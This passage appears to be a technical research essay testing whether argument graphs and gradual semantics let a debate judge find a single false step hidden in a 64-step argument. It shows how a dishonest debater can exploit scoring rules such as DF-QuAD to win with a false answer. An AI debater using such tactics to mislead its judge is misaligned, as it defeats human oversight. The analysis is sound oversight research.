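The numbers 64 and 65 match a known correspondence. Prakken explains that when all the rules come from classical logic and there are no preferences, the preferred extensions correspond to the maximal consistent subsets of the premises, which are the consistent subsets to which no other premise can be added without a contradiction. The 64 steps and $h$ are inconsistent together, but leaving out any one of them removes the contradiction, so there are 65 maximal consistent subsets. If $h$ is an axiom, it can't be left out, so there are 64.

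Without the transpositions, H and R wouldn't attack each other even when nothing can attack H, and both semantics would accept that $G$ is true and that $G$ is false. Prakken shows the same kind of failure with an example about a wedding ring and a party animal. No extension contains contradictory conclusions if the strict rules are closed under transposition, the axioms are consistent, and any preferences meet some mild conditions. All four cases meet these conditions.

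Too many strict rules can also leave unrelated claims undecided. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if the graph contains every classically valid inference, someone can combine all 64 steps with H to argue that an unrelated claim elsewhere in the debate is false. Only undecided arguments attack this argument, so grounded semantics leaves the unrelated claim undecided. Prakken calls this contamination. It doesn't arise with the single rule used here, and ASPIC+ can also avoid it by excluding arguments with inconsistent premises.

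Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, object that ASPIC+ isn't general enough for conflicts among more than two statements, particularly in database languages without negation. They let several arguments jointly attack another. Alice's argument is in a language with negation, so the transposed rules can already represent a conflict among 65 statements.

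Ho and Schlobach also distinguish three kinds of answer. A possible answer follows from at least one maximal consistent subset of the premises, a plausible answer follows from every such subset, and a surest answer follows from the premises that all of them share. In their example, a database records that Victor teaches a graduate course, which implies he is a researcher, and that he is a teaching assistant, which implies he is not. So "Victor is a researcher" is a possible answer. Likewise, when H rests on an ordinary premise, both $G$ and its negation are possible answers. When H rests only on axioms, its conclusion that $G$ is false is a surest answer.

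### Why not count the extensions?

A judge might side with H because it is in 64 extensions and R is in only one. Counting gives the right answer here, but the ratio depends only on how many premises each side used. Suppose R has $n$ premises and H has $m$, and the premises are jointly inconsistent but become consistent if any one is removed. Each preferred extension leaves out one premise. H is in the $n$ extensions that leave out one of R's premises, and R is in the $m$ extensions that leave out one of H's, so counting favours whichever argument has fewer premises.

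This would penalise an honest debater with a long argument. If all 64 of Alice's steps were true and Bob made up a single false premise $h$, the count would still be 64 to 1 against her, and each further true step would add to it.

The dispute over RSA-2048 shows the same problem when the honest side defends a proof. Alice falsely argues that the number is prime, and Bob defends a proof that his primality test is reliable. Each argument consists of two claims. If the test result is an axiom, each side has two premises open to attack, and preferred semantics returns four extensions, two for each side. If Bob then writes out his proof in 100 lines for the judge to check, Alice's false claim is in 100 extensions and Bob's true claim is in two.

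The count also depends on whether Alice's inference is strict or defeasible. If the step from her 64 claims to $G$ is defeasible, H's conclusion can attack it directly, and ASPIC+ doesn't require transpositions of defeasible rules. There are then only two preferred extensions, one with R and one with H, and both contain all 64 claims. So the preferred extensions can split 64 to 1 or 1 to 1 over the same disagreement.

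### Lotteries and prefaces

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, is a conflict of the same shape. It seems reasonable to believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, but one ticket is certain to win, so these beliefs can't all be true. With 64 tickets, the certainty that one will win and the belief that 63 particular tickets will lose imply that the remaining ticket will win. The resulting graph is like the one in which nothing can attack H, with "this ticket will lose" in place of each step.

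When equally good arguments conflict as a group and nothing singles out one of them to reject, none of them is justified. John Pollock, to whom Prakken traces the argument-based approach to this kind of reasoning, called this collective defeat. Grounded semantics gives this result for R, leaving all 64 steps undecided, although 63 of them are true and each had a 63 in 64 chance of being true. Preferred semantics doesn't sceptically accept any of the steps either, because each is missing from one extension.

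In David Makinson's preface paradox (1965), an author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that the book surely contains an error somewhere. Bob's objection is similar when he has no separate argument against $G$ and says only that an argument this long must contain a mistake.

The preface differs from the lottery in how learning about the other items affects the last one. Suppose each of 64 statements independently has a 4% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is about 93%, so the author's admission is reasonable. But if she learns that 63 of the statements are right, the last one still has only a 4% chance of being wrong, and she should withdraw her admission instead of rejecting that statement. In the lottery, learning that 63 tickets have lost makes it certain that the last one has won.

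Pollock later revised his theory so that it would treat the two paradoxes differently. In Bob's case, the difference depends on why he thinks there is an error. A separate proof that $G$ is false stays good however many steps the judge confirms, but a general suspicion of long arguments weakens as the judge confirms more steps. If the graph includes Bob's objection only as a premise, the transposed rules produce the same 64 counterarguments in both situations. To represent the difference, the graph must also include his reason and the argument that confirming the other steps undermines a general suspicion.

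### The same graph gets the same verdict

In all four cases, the verdict depended only on the graph, because a semantics is by definition a function from graphs to verdicts. So if an honest debate and a dishonest one produce the same graph, any given semantics returns the same verdict for both.

Alice and Bob can easily produce such a pair of debates. In one, $G$ is false, one of Alice's steps is false, and Bob honestly presents a short argument H with one premise. In the other, $G$ is true, all 64 steps are true, and Bob's premise is false. Until the judge checks something, both debates have 64 plausible steps, a valid inference and an objection with one plausible premise. A semantics that accepts R is wrong about the first debate, and one that rejects R is wrong about the second. Grounded semantics avoids both mistakes by leaving R and H undecided, but the judge then has to decide who loses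 an undecided debate.

Bob doesn't need H. He can enter a joint objection, that at least one of the 64 steps is false, as an ordinary premise. It isn't the negation of any step, so it doesn't attack any of them directly, but together with any 63 steps it implies that the remaining one is false. All 64 steps together imply that the objection is false. There are again 65 preferred extensions and an empty grounded extension. The graph is the same whether the objection is honest or dishonest, so no semantics can resolve the near-symmetry that Barnes and Christiano described.

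The argument assumes that the two graphs are the same, but the judge's views, which ASPIC+ can represent as preferences, can sometimes make them differ. Under the weakest-link rule that Prakken describes, an argument is roughly as strong as its weakest uncertain part. If the judge finds $h$ more credible than every one of Alice's steps, R's attack on $h$ fails and the verdict is the same as if nothing could attack H. If the judge finds $h$ less credible than every step, the counterarguments fail and grounded semantics accepts R. In both cases the judge's ranking decides the outcome, as it did in the holiday debate.

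A weak preference can also make the verdict look more precise than it is. Suppose the judge finds step 17 slightly less credible than everything else in the graph, including $h$. Every counterargument except $B_{17}$ relies on step 17 and is therefore too weak to succeed. Grounded semantics then accepts H and the other 63 steps and rejects step 17. If the judge's hunch is unrelated to the truth, the rejected step is the wrong one 63 times out of 64, even when $G$ is false and R deserves to lose.

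### Can the judge settle the short argument instead?

One could argue that the graph still helps even though the semantics can't find the error. Once H is in the graph, the judge can check H, which may have only two or three steps, instead of searching Alice's 64. If H is sound, its conclusion becomes an axiom and R loses under both semantics. If H is unsound, it drops out and R is accepted again.

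This reply is right for questions with a short argument against the false answer. A true answer has no sound argument against it, so H can't mislead a judge who checks it correctly. The reply also improves on the rules in Barnes and Christiano's experiments, which required Bob to point to a flaw. With transposed rules in the graph, he can defeat R without locating one.

But a judge who has checked a sound argument that $G$ is false can conclude by ordinary logic, without the graph, that Alice's argument for $G$ has an error somewhere. The graph makes this explicit, which could stop a tired or careless judge from being swayed by 64 steps that all look fine, but it gives an attentive judge no new information about $G$.

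Alice can also dispute H. If H rests on a premise the judge can't check directly, she can build another 64-step argument that this premise is false. The new argument conflicts with the premise in the same way R conflicted with H, and neither semantics settles the conflict. The dispute ends only when it reaches something the judge can check.

The reply also depends on H being short, and Barnes and Christiano thought that the honest side would often need a long argument too. If H also has 64 steps, preferred semantics returns 128 extensions, with R in half of them and H in the other half, and grounded semantics accepts neither. If Bob can't write down any argument, he must again guess or make a joint objection. Bob's best case therefore requires a short argument, and whether he has one depends on the question and the debaters, not on the choice of semantics.

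### When the false step is an inference

So far the inference from the 64 claims to $G$ has been valid, and the error has been in one of the claims. The error in an ordinary-language argument can also be in an inference. In the physics trees of Barnes and Christiano, an argument was flawed if one of its final answers was wrong or if a node didn't follow from the nodes below it. In the second case, Alice's claims could all be true and still fail to establish her answer.

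ASPIC+ can't represent this error if the inference is a strict rule, because nothing can attack a strict inference. *Rationality Postulates* suggests that strict rules can be seen as defeasible rules whose exceptions lie outside the current universe of discourse. On this view, whoever draws the graph has ruled out the exception on which Bob's objection depends.

The semantics still returns a verdict, but a misleading one. Suppose that all 64 claims are true, the inference is invalid, and Bob has a sound H that nothing can attack. Preferred semantics returns the same 64 extensions as before, and each leaves out a true claim. R loses, as it should, but for the wrong reason, since the fault is in the inference. If the judge then checked all 64 claims and entered them as axioms, nothing could attack anything, and both semantics would accept both $G$ and its negation. The guarantee of consistency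 would no longer apply, because the axioms contradict one another under the strict rules. The judge could at least tell from the contradiction that one of the rules is bad.

If the inference is treated as defeasible, H now attacks R at its last step, so grounded semantics accepts H and all 64 claims and rejects R. This is correct if the inference is the faulty step, but if one of the claims is false, the semantics accepts it along with the rest. Bob can also attack a defeasible inference without disputing its conclusion, but only if the rule has a name in the system's language that his argument can refer to. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* deliberately leaves some defeasible rules unnamed because a designer may want to protect them from this kind of attack.

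Graphs with attack and support links have a simpler version of the problem. Both kinds of link connect one argument to another, so attacks can target only arguments, and the semantics gives a link no status of its own. If Alice supports $G$ with a true but irrelevant claim, Bob can attack the claim or $G$ itself, but not the connection between them. Han and colleagues use a version in which each link has its own weight, so a model scoring the argument can mark down a weak connection separately from a weak claim. Bob still can't dispute that weight with an argument inside the graph.

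The remedy is to make the inference a node. Barnes and Christiano did something similar with meta-debate. Every round included an extra question about which answer was better given that round's claims, and the honest debater could take the debate to that question if the claims were true but misleading. In ASPIC+, the counterpart is an ordinary premise of the form "if these claims are true, so is that one". This causes a problem when the original inference held only as a rule of thumb. Prakken gives the example that men usually have no beard. Treating this as a strict conditional would let someone infer that a person with a beard usually isn't a man.

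Alice's tree has 64 final claims and 63 inferences that combine claims to support another claim. With every inference written as a premise, her argument has 127 premises that could be false. A sound H that nothing can attack then produces 127 preferred extensions, where 64 reject a final claim and 63 reject an inference.

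## Do numerical strengths or probabilities expose the false argument?

A judge might rate each of Alice's 64 steps 98% likely to be true. Her answer follows only if all 64 are true, so these small doubts should add up to a large one, even if nobody knows which step is wrong. Grounded and preferred semantics can't take the doubts into account, because they only sort arguments into in, out and undecided. Gradual semantics can, but the rule that many systems built on language models use makes her answer look almost certain.

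### How DF-QuAD computes a strength

The rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* to compare the options in a decision by the arguments for and against each. It is called "discontinuity-free" because an earlier method could produce sudden jumps in the scores.

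An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. For any other argument, let $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ be the strengths of its supporters and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ the strengths of its attackers. DF-QuAD combines each group separately:

$$v_s = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i), \qquad v_a = 1 - \prod_j (1 - a_j)$$

A group with no members counts as 0. The difference between the two totals then moves the base score $v_0$ up or down:

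$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s \geq v_a \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_s < v_a \end{cases}$$

The argument's strength moves towards 1 if support wins, or towards 0 if attack wins, by that fraction of the remaining distance. For the main claim in the carbon tax debate, this gives $0.7 + 0.3 \times (0.8 - 0.6) = 0.76$.

Ng and colleagues use DF-QuAD in MArgE, their claim-checking system. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write and score arguments so that DF-QuAD gives the right verdict. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) applies DF-QuAD to debates in the European Parliament. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) uses QuAD, the predecessor of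 DF-QuAD, as the standard for judging how well language models rank arguments.

Freedman, Cunningham and their colleagues set the central claim's base score at 0.5, as Ng and colleagues do in one of their two set-ups. The claim's final score is then above 0.5 exactly when its supporters outweigh its attackers.

### Sixty-four plausible steps

Suppose Alice's answer $G$ is the central claim, with a base score of 0.5, and each of her 64 steps is a separate supporter with a score of 0.98. The steps have no attackers, so they keep their scores. Their combined support is $v_s = 1 - 0.02^{64}$, which is within $10^{-108}$ of 1, so $G$'s final score is 1.00.

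Bob now enters his short argument that $G$ is false, and the scorer gives it 0.95. The strength of $G$ drops to $0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.525$. MArgE answers "true" at 0.5 or above, so Alice still wins. The system from Freedman and colleagues can also answer "uncertain" for strengths near the middle, which would probably include 0.525, but it would have answered "true" before Bob's objection.

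A stronger objection hardly helps. Even if Bob's argument is certain and scores 1, $G$ falls only about $10^{-109}$ below 0.5. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish a number that close to 0.5 from 0.5 itself, so the verdict would depend on rounding.

Finding the false step doesn't help either. If the judge discovers that step 17 is false and its score drops to 0, the other 63 supporters still bring $G$ to 1.00, even though the judge now knows the argument is broken. Even if Bob attacks every step with a separate objection of strength 0.95, which lowers each step to 0.049, the 64 supporters combine to 0.96 and $G$ ends up at 0.98.

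Low scores for bad arguments, such as the 0.05 that MArgE's scorer gave two fabrications, don't solve this. Sixty-four supporters at 0.05 combine to 0.96, more than Bob's 0.95. Alice can win by producing enough separate arguments, even when the scorer rates all of them as nearly worthless.

Quadratic Energy, the rule that Alfano and colleagues use, has the same problem as DF-QuAD. It adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. Alice's 64 steps add 62.72 and Bob's objection subtracts 0.95, so $G$ stays at 1.00 to two decimals with or without the objection. Bob would need 67 such objections to push $G$ below 0.5.

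### Linked premises counted as separate reasons

The expression $1 - \prod(1 - s_i)$ is the probability that at least one of several independent claims is true. It is a sensible way to combine convergent support, in which each premise supports the conclusion separately. If two witnesses independently say they saw John in Holland Park and each is 80% reliable, the conclusion still has support if one of them is wrong, and DF-QuAD combines their testimony to 0.96.

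Alice's steps are linked, so her conclusion follows only if all of them are true. "John was in Holland Park" and "Holland Park is in London" are linked in the same way, since neither shows that John was in London without the other. DF-QuAD computes the probability that at least one premise is true, which is nearly irrelevant when premises are linked. Each further plausible step therefore makes Alice's answer look stronger, even though it adds another way for the argument to fail.

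The formula is only part of the cause. Each support link joins one argument to another, so this kind of graph can't show that the 64 steps support the conclusion jointly. Drawing Alice's argument as a tree, with two subclaims under each claim, doesn't help, because the two subclaims are still separate supporters.

These systems weren't designed for proofs. MArgE asks each of its three models for at most three arguments per claim, and the arguments are meant to be separate pros and cons, so treating them as convergent is reasonable. That treatment becomes a problem when a debater breaks a single line of reasoning into steps, as recursive debate requires. The system of Freedman and colleagues accepts any number of direct supporters, so it would accept all 64 steps.

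### Joint support

The obvious repair is to let a support link start from a set of arguments. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) defines support this way because accepting just one of an argument's several premises doesn't commit anyone to accepting the argument. *Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal* (2020) adds a similar relation to Dung's graphs.

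Abstract dialectical frameworks, which Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran introduced in 2010, are more general. Each node has its own acceptance condition, a logical formula about the nodes it depends on. The condition for $G$ would be that all 64 steps are accepted. If the judge finds step 17 false, $G$ correctly loses its support. If the judge finds nothing wrong and nobody objects, all 64 steps are accepted and so is $G$.

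Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, extend numerical rules to premises that attack or support jointly. They first compute one strength for each set of premises, then combine these strengths with a rule such as DF-QuAD. They list several principles for the first step. For example, a set should be no stronger than its weakest member, and adding a premise should never make it stronger. Multiplying the premises' strengths satisfies all the principles, and so does taking the minimum, the weakest-link rule. Using the sum or the maximum satisfies only the principle that a set with one member has that member's strength.

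Their example is a picnic, which is a bad idea only if both bad weather is forecast and no friends are around. Suppose the base scores are 1 for the picnic, 0.1 for bad weather and 0.2 for absent friends. If the two problems attack jointly, their strength is 0.02 under the product rule and 0.1 under the weakest-link rule, which leaves the picnic at 0.98 or 0.9. If they attacked separately, DF-QuAD would lower the picnic's strength to 0.72, even though either problem alone is harmless.

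The weakest-link rule gives the set of Alice's 64 steps a strength of 0.98, and the product rule gives it $0.98^{64} \approx 0.27$. The table shows how each strength affects $G$ when its base score is 0.5.

| How the 64 steps support $G$ | $G$ without an objection | $G$ with an objection of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, Quadratic Energy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separately, DF-QuAD | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| Jointly, weakest link, then DF-QuAD | 0.99 | 0.515 |
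| Jointly, product, then DF-QuAD | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The weakest-link rule barely changes the outcome. It ignores the number of steps, so an argument with 64 steps at 0.98 is as strong as an argument with one. The product rule does let Bob win with his objection. If he doesn't object, though, $G$ still ends up above 0.5, because in DF-QuAD even a weak support raises the base score. To make 0.27 the final strength of $G$, the designer would have to set its base score to 0, so that all its strength comes from its support.

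### The price for long true arguments

All the numbers in the table would be the same if Alice's 64 steps were true and Bob's objection were a plausible falsehood. The product rule would then reject a correct answer. Even with no objection, any argument with 35 or more steps scored at 0.98 each has a joint strength below 0.5. For 64 true steps to reach 0.5, the scorer would have to give each one about 0.989, or 0.9992 to reach 0.95. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect even 99% from a judge.

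The rule also rewards a debater for explaining less. If Alice bundles her 64 steps into eight premises of eight steps each, and the scorer finds each bundle as plausible as a single step, her joint strength rises from 0.27 to 0.85. A good scorer would score a bundle of eight claims lower than a single claim, but judges break arguments into small steps because they are bad at judging large ones.

Rapberger and colleagues prove that every convergent semantics in their family satisfies anonymity. This means that if two graphs have the same shape and the same base scores, matching nodes get the same strengths. An honest debate and a dishonest one with matching graphs and base scores therefore get the same strengths. Anonymity also applies within one graph. If Alice's 64 steps have equal base scores and equivalent positions, they all get the same strength, so no semantics of this kind can single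 out the false one.

One can check this on the graph in which Bob's argument that $G$ is false is certain. That argument and any 63 of the steps jointly attack the remaining step. Under the product rule, the strengths never settle. All 64 steps start at 0.98, so each faces a joint attack of $0.98^{63} \approx 0.28$ and falls to 0.71. At that strength the joint attacks are negligible, so all the steps return to 0.98 and the cycle repeats. Rapberger and colleagues found that their semantics converged on about 90% of the synthetic frameworks they tried, so such cases do occur. Under the weakest-link rule, the strengths settle with all 64 steps just below 0.5, which is a numerical version of "undecided" for the 63 true steps as well as the false one.

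### Probabilities over graphs and beliefs in arguments

Base scores don't have to be probabilities. For instance, MArgE's scorer gives each argument one of seven labels based on its relevance, factuality and ambiguity, and the system converts the label to a number. So one could object that DF-QuAD was never meant to estimate the probability of $G$. Probabilistic argumentation is meant to estimate this probability, and researchers distinguish two approaches to it.

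The constellations approach represents uncertainty about which arguments and attacks are in the graph. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) recommends it for cases where one party isn't sure which arguments the other knows about. In 2011, Hengfei Li, Nir Oren and Timothy Norman proposed a framework that puts a probability distribution over the subgraphs of a Dung graph. The probability that an argument is accepted is the total probability of the subgraphs in which it is accepted under a given semantics.

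Listing a probability for every subgraph is impractical, so a common shortcut is to give each argument and attack its own probability and assume that they are independent. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) mostly does this too. In the Ralph example, his fishing trip is attacked by the Mother's Day visit, which is attacked in turn by the parents' vacation. Suppose the visit is in the graph with probability 0.5 and the vacation with probability 0.6. Fishing fails only if the visit is in the graph and the vacation isn't, which has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ if the two are independent. Grounded semantics therefore accepts fishing with probability 0.8. Without independence, the same two probabilities can give different results. If the vacation is always in the graph when the visit is, fishing is accepted with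 probability 1. If the vacation is missing only when the visit is in the graph, fishing is accepted with probability 0.6.

In the epistemic approach, which Anthony Hunter and Matthias Thimm helped develop, everyone agrees on the graph, and the probabilities are degrees of belief in the arguments. Because both kinds of uncertainty can occur together, *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) separates the probability that an argument is in the graph from the probability that it is accepted.

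The epistemic approach fits this case because the uncertainty is about whether Alice's 64 steps are true. They are certainly in the graph, since she wrote them all down. The approach usually requires coherence, meaning that a person's beliefs in an argument and in its attacker add up to at most 1. A judge who is 95% sure of Bob's argument can then be at most 5% sure that $G$ is true. This already improves on DF-QuAD, where the same objection left $G$ at 0.525.

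That judge can still assign each of Alice's steps a probability of 98% if there are enough steps. With 40 steps, the chance that at least one is false is at most $40 \times 0.02 = 0.8$, so $G$ would have a probability of at least 0.2. That exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the judge would have to change at least one of these probabilities. With 48 or more steps, they can all hold together. So Alice can make her argument long enough that a judge who rejects her answer has no reason to doubt any particular step by more than 2%.

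### From 0 to 63/64

If Bob has no argument of his own that the judge believes, the probability of $G$ has to come from the steps. Take the case where $G$ is false and exactly one step is false, with each step equally likely to be the one. Every step is true with probability 63/64, or about 0.984. Assuming independence, the probability that all 64 are true is

$$\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{64} \approx 0.37.$$

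The correct probability that all the steps are true is 0, because one step is always false. The individual probabilities and the multiplication are correct, so the error comes from treating the steps as independent.

Without that assumption, the same 64 probabilities allow the chance that all the steps are true to be anything from 0 to 63/64. It can't exceed the chance that one particular step is true, which is 63/64, and it reaches this limit if the steps are always either all true or all false. The chance that at least one step is false is at most the sum of the individual chances, $64 \times 1/64 = 1$, and it reaches 1 if no two steps are ever false together. Alice's argument is this worst case, because each split of a false claim leaves exactly one false claim.

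Knowing something about how the errors are related narrows the range. Suppose the steps fall into eight groups of eight, where each group rests on a single physical approximation and is true or false as a whole. If the groups are independent, the probability that all 64 steps are true is $(63/64)^8 \approx 0.88$. An honest argument might well have this structure, and multiplying all 64 step probabilities would then give a value that is much too low.

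The calculation that gave 0.37 assumes that $G$ is false, but the judge doesn't know that. Suppose the judge thinks $G$ is 50% likely. If $G$ is true, all the steps are true, and if it is false, one of them is false. Each step is then true with probability 127/128. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.61, so the judge would become more confident in $G$ just from seeing it divided into 64 pieces. But Alice can write this argument whether or not $G$ is true, so it shouldn't change the judge's confidence. The correct probability is still 0.5, which is again the lowest value that the individual probabilities allow.

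Numerical rules for linked premises correspond to points in this range. *An Approach to Characterize Graded Entailment of Arguments through a Label-based Framework* (2019) requires a rule for combining supporters to be a t-norm, an operation that generalises the logical "and" to numbers between 0 and 1. The minimum is a t-norm and gives the top of the range. The product is another and gives the value under independence. The Łukasiewicz t-norm subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, stopping at 0, and gives the bottom. For 64 steps scored 63/64 each, the three rules return 0.98, 0.37 and 0. Choosing between them means assuming something about how the errors are related, and the step scores contain no information about that.

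A system could return the whole range instead of one number. Epistemic graphs, a later development of the epistemic approach, work with all the probability distributions that fit the graph and its constraints, according to *smProbLog* (2023). For Alice's steps alone, the range is 0 to 63/64, which is correct but gives the judge no new information. Other methods need the missing information as an input. According to *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022), earlier work on the epistemic approach to structured arguments assumes a given probability distribution over the whole language, which includes how likely the steps are to be true together.

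### Answers conditioned on one another

An honest debater may be sure that one of two claims is false without knowing which. Giving each claim 50% would leave this out, because two independent claims at 50% would both be true a quarter of the time. Barnes and Christiano's rule for conditional probabilities was meant to supply this information. When one debater asked a question, both debaters conditioned their answers on the answers the asker had given to the asker's own earlier questions.

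These conditional probabilities are what the multiplication needs. For any set of steps, however they are related, the probability that all are true equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. For Alice's argument, Bob's numbers give

$$\frac{63}{64} \times \frac{62}{63} \times \frac{61}{62} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0}{1} = 0.$$

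So the product rule isn't wrong in itself. If the scores in the graph were conditional probabilities of this kind, the rule would give $G$'s steps a joint strength of exactly 0. DF-QuAD with separate supporters would still return 1.00, because Bob's first few numbers are close to 1.

The scorers in current systems don't produce such numbers. MArgE's scorer takes an argument and the claim it supports or attacks, and the scoring model of Freedman and colleagues takes the main claim, one argument, and whether that argument is for or against the claim. Neither takes the other steps as input. They could easily be added, but a scorer that found the first 63 steps plausible would probably give the last one about 0.98 as well. The dependence between errors is hard to detect in small groups of steps. In Alice's argument, two given steps are both true with probability 62/64. If the errors were independent,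 the probability would be $(63/64)^2$, only 1/4096 higher. For 32 steps, the probability is 0.5, compared with about 0.6 if the errors were independent, but to detect that gap, the scorer has to judge half the argument as a whole.

Debaters could state the numbers themselves, as Barnes and Christiano wanted. If the debater with the better number simply won, a debater who claimed 99.99% for a statement that is really 98% likely would win 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano's scoring rule prevents this exaggeration by heavily penalising misplaced confidence, but it works only if the judge can eventually find out whether the statement was true. Here the decisive statement is that the last step is false if all the others are true, and Bob's only reason for it is still his belief that $G$ is false.

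## How many steps must be checked when the whole graph is in view?

A judge who can't identify the false step from the graph or the scores has to check steps. A check is one question about a single step, which the judge answers correctly. Judges can make only a limited number of checks, so a graph would help if it reduced the number needed. It lets the judge skip statements irrelevant to the conclusion. For the remaining statements, the number of checks needed depends on how easily a few errors could reverse the conclusion, and a theorem by Li and colleagues sets a minimum that no semantics can lower.

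### Removing the padding

Suppose Alice defends $G$ with 200 statements. Her 64 steps are among them, and the other 136 are background, side issues and answers to objections that nobody pursued. The judge can start at $G$ and follow the links backwards to the arguments that attack or support it, then to the arguments that attack or support those, until no new arguments turn up. If this search reaches only the 64 steps, the judge can ignore everything else.

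Checking only the arguments found by the backward search is safe if the semantics satisfies directionality, one of the criteria that Baroni and Giacomin (2007) proposed in *On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics*. A set of arguments is unattacked if no argument outside it attacks any member. A directional semantics gives an unattacked set the same verdicts whether or not the rest of the graph is there. In a graph of attacks, the backward search always produces an unattacked set, because it would have included any outside attacker.

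In their survey *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, van der Torre and Vesic report that Baroni and Giacomin proved directionality for grounded and preferred semantics and disproved it for stable semantics. Stable semantics requires an accepted set to attack every argument outside it. Suppose Alice adds a paradoxical remark that is unrelated to $G$ and attacked only by itself. No accepted set can contain the remark or attack it, so the graph has no stable extension, and Alice has prevented a verdict on $G$. Under grounded and preferred semantics, the remark is undecided and every other argument keeps its status.

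Some gradual semantics have a similar property, in which one argument can affect another's strength only if a path of links leads from the first to the second. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) lists five, including DF-QuAD and Quadratic Energy.

In ASPIC+, the search has to account for what each argument contains. If Bob has an argument H that nothing can attack and that attacks nothing, no path of attacks leads from H to Alice's argument R. But all 64 counterarguments that attack R contain H and would disappear without it. The judge therefore has to keep every statement that occurs inside an argument the search reaches.

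Alice can also defeat the search by linking the padding to $G$. If she lists all 200 statements as premises, the search reaches all of them. To drop the extra 136, the judge must first use logic or physics to establish that the 64 steps are enough, because the semantics doesn't determine this.

### Which of the 64 steps comes first?

Some research on argument graphs examines which open questions are still worth settling. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) describes work by Odekerken and colleagues on incomplete graphs, in which some arguments and attacks may or may not be present. They call an argument stable if its status is the same however the uncertain parts turn out. This sense of "stable" is unrelated to stable semantics. An uncertain part is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of findings that would make the argument stable.

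We can apply this to Alice's argument by giving each step an uncertain objection, which is present if the step is false and absent if it is true. One present objection is enough to reject R for good, but R is securely accepted only once the judge has ruled out all 64. Every objection is therefore relevant, and even after 63 checks find nothing wrong, the last one is still relevant and R isn't stable. The analysis excludes the padding but doesn't reduce the 64 steps the judge must check to accept R.

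Ranking the arguments might work better than listing them. Kampik and colleagues compare four ways to measure how much one argument contributes to another's strength. The simplest is to remove the argument and measure the change in the other's strength. A variant first deletes the attacks and supports that the removed argument receives. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the argument's base score. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average effect of adding the argument, over every order in which all the arguments could be added.

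All four measures give a 64-way tie. Suppose each step supports $G$ separately with a score of 0.98, $G$ has a base score of 0.5, and the rule is DF-QuAD. Removing any one step lowers $G$ by the same amount, which is less than $10^{-107}$. If every step scored 1, removing one would have no effect, even though together they raise $G$ from 0.5 to 1. Shapley values are not zero here because they add up to the total change in strength, but each of the 64 steps gets the same value, $0.5/64$, or about 0.008. Joint support under the product rule also produces a tie, because rejecting any one step reduces the joint strength to 0.

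Like the gradual semantics, these measures can't distinguish steps with equal scores and equivalent positions, so the judge can do no better than choosing at random. Eight checks then have a probability of $8/64$, or 12.5%, of finding the false step.

Different scores would break the tie. Under the product rule, the gradient is largest for the step with the lowest score, so a judge who followed it would check the least plausible step first. This is sensible if false steps tend to look less plausible than true ones, but in Alice's argument they don't.

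The measures can also disagree in less regular graphs. In one of Kampik and colleagues' examples, removing an argument raises the main claim's strength from about 0.37 to 0.5, so the argument seems to count against the claim. But slightly increasing the argument's base score also raises the claim's strength. These measures explain where an argument's strength comes from, but a step can contribute a great deal whether it is true or false.

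It may be better to rank sets of steps than single steps. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) extends the measures to sets of arguments, and gives an example in which two arguments each lower the strength of the main claim alone but raise it together. Ranking pairs doesn't break the tie in Alice's argument, since all 2,016 pairs of steps are equivalent too. Sets matter when an argument has some redundancy. If Alice supports $G$ by three separate routes, rejecting one step leaves two routes intact, but rejecting one step from each route removes all support for $G$. The number of checks the judge needs depends on which sets of errors would reverse the conclusion and how likely a check is to land in one of them.

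### Measuring exposure to hidden errors

Li and colleagues answer this with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity, which studies how many inputs an algorithm must read to work out an answer. The judge can check an argument's final claims, or leaves. An aggregator computes the conclusion's truth value from those of the leaves, and Alice has claimed a value for each leaf. A sensitive block is a set of leaves for which reversing all the claimed values reverses the conclusion.

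The fractional block sensitivity $\rho$ is the solution of a linear program, a problem in which one maximises a sum under linear constraints. Give each sensitive block $B$ a weight $w_B \geq 0$ and

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{B \text{ containing } i} w_B \leq 1 \ \text{ for every leaf } i.$$

Every linear program has a companion, its dual, and here both have the same solution. The dual gives each leaf $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$ and asks one to

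$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i} t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \text{ in } B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

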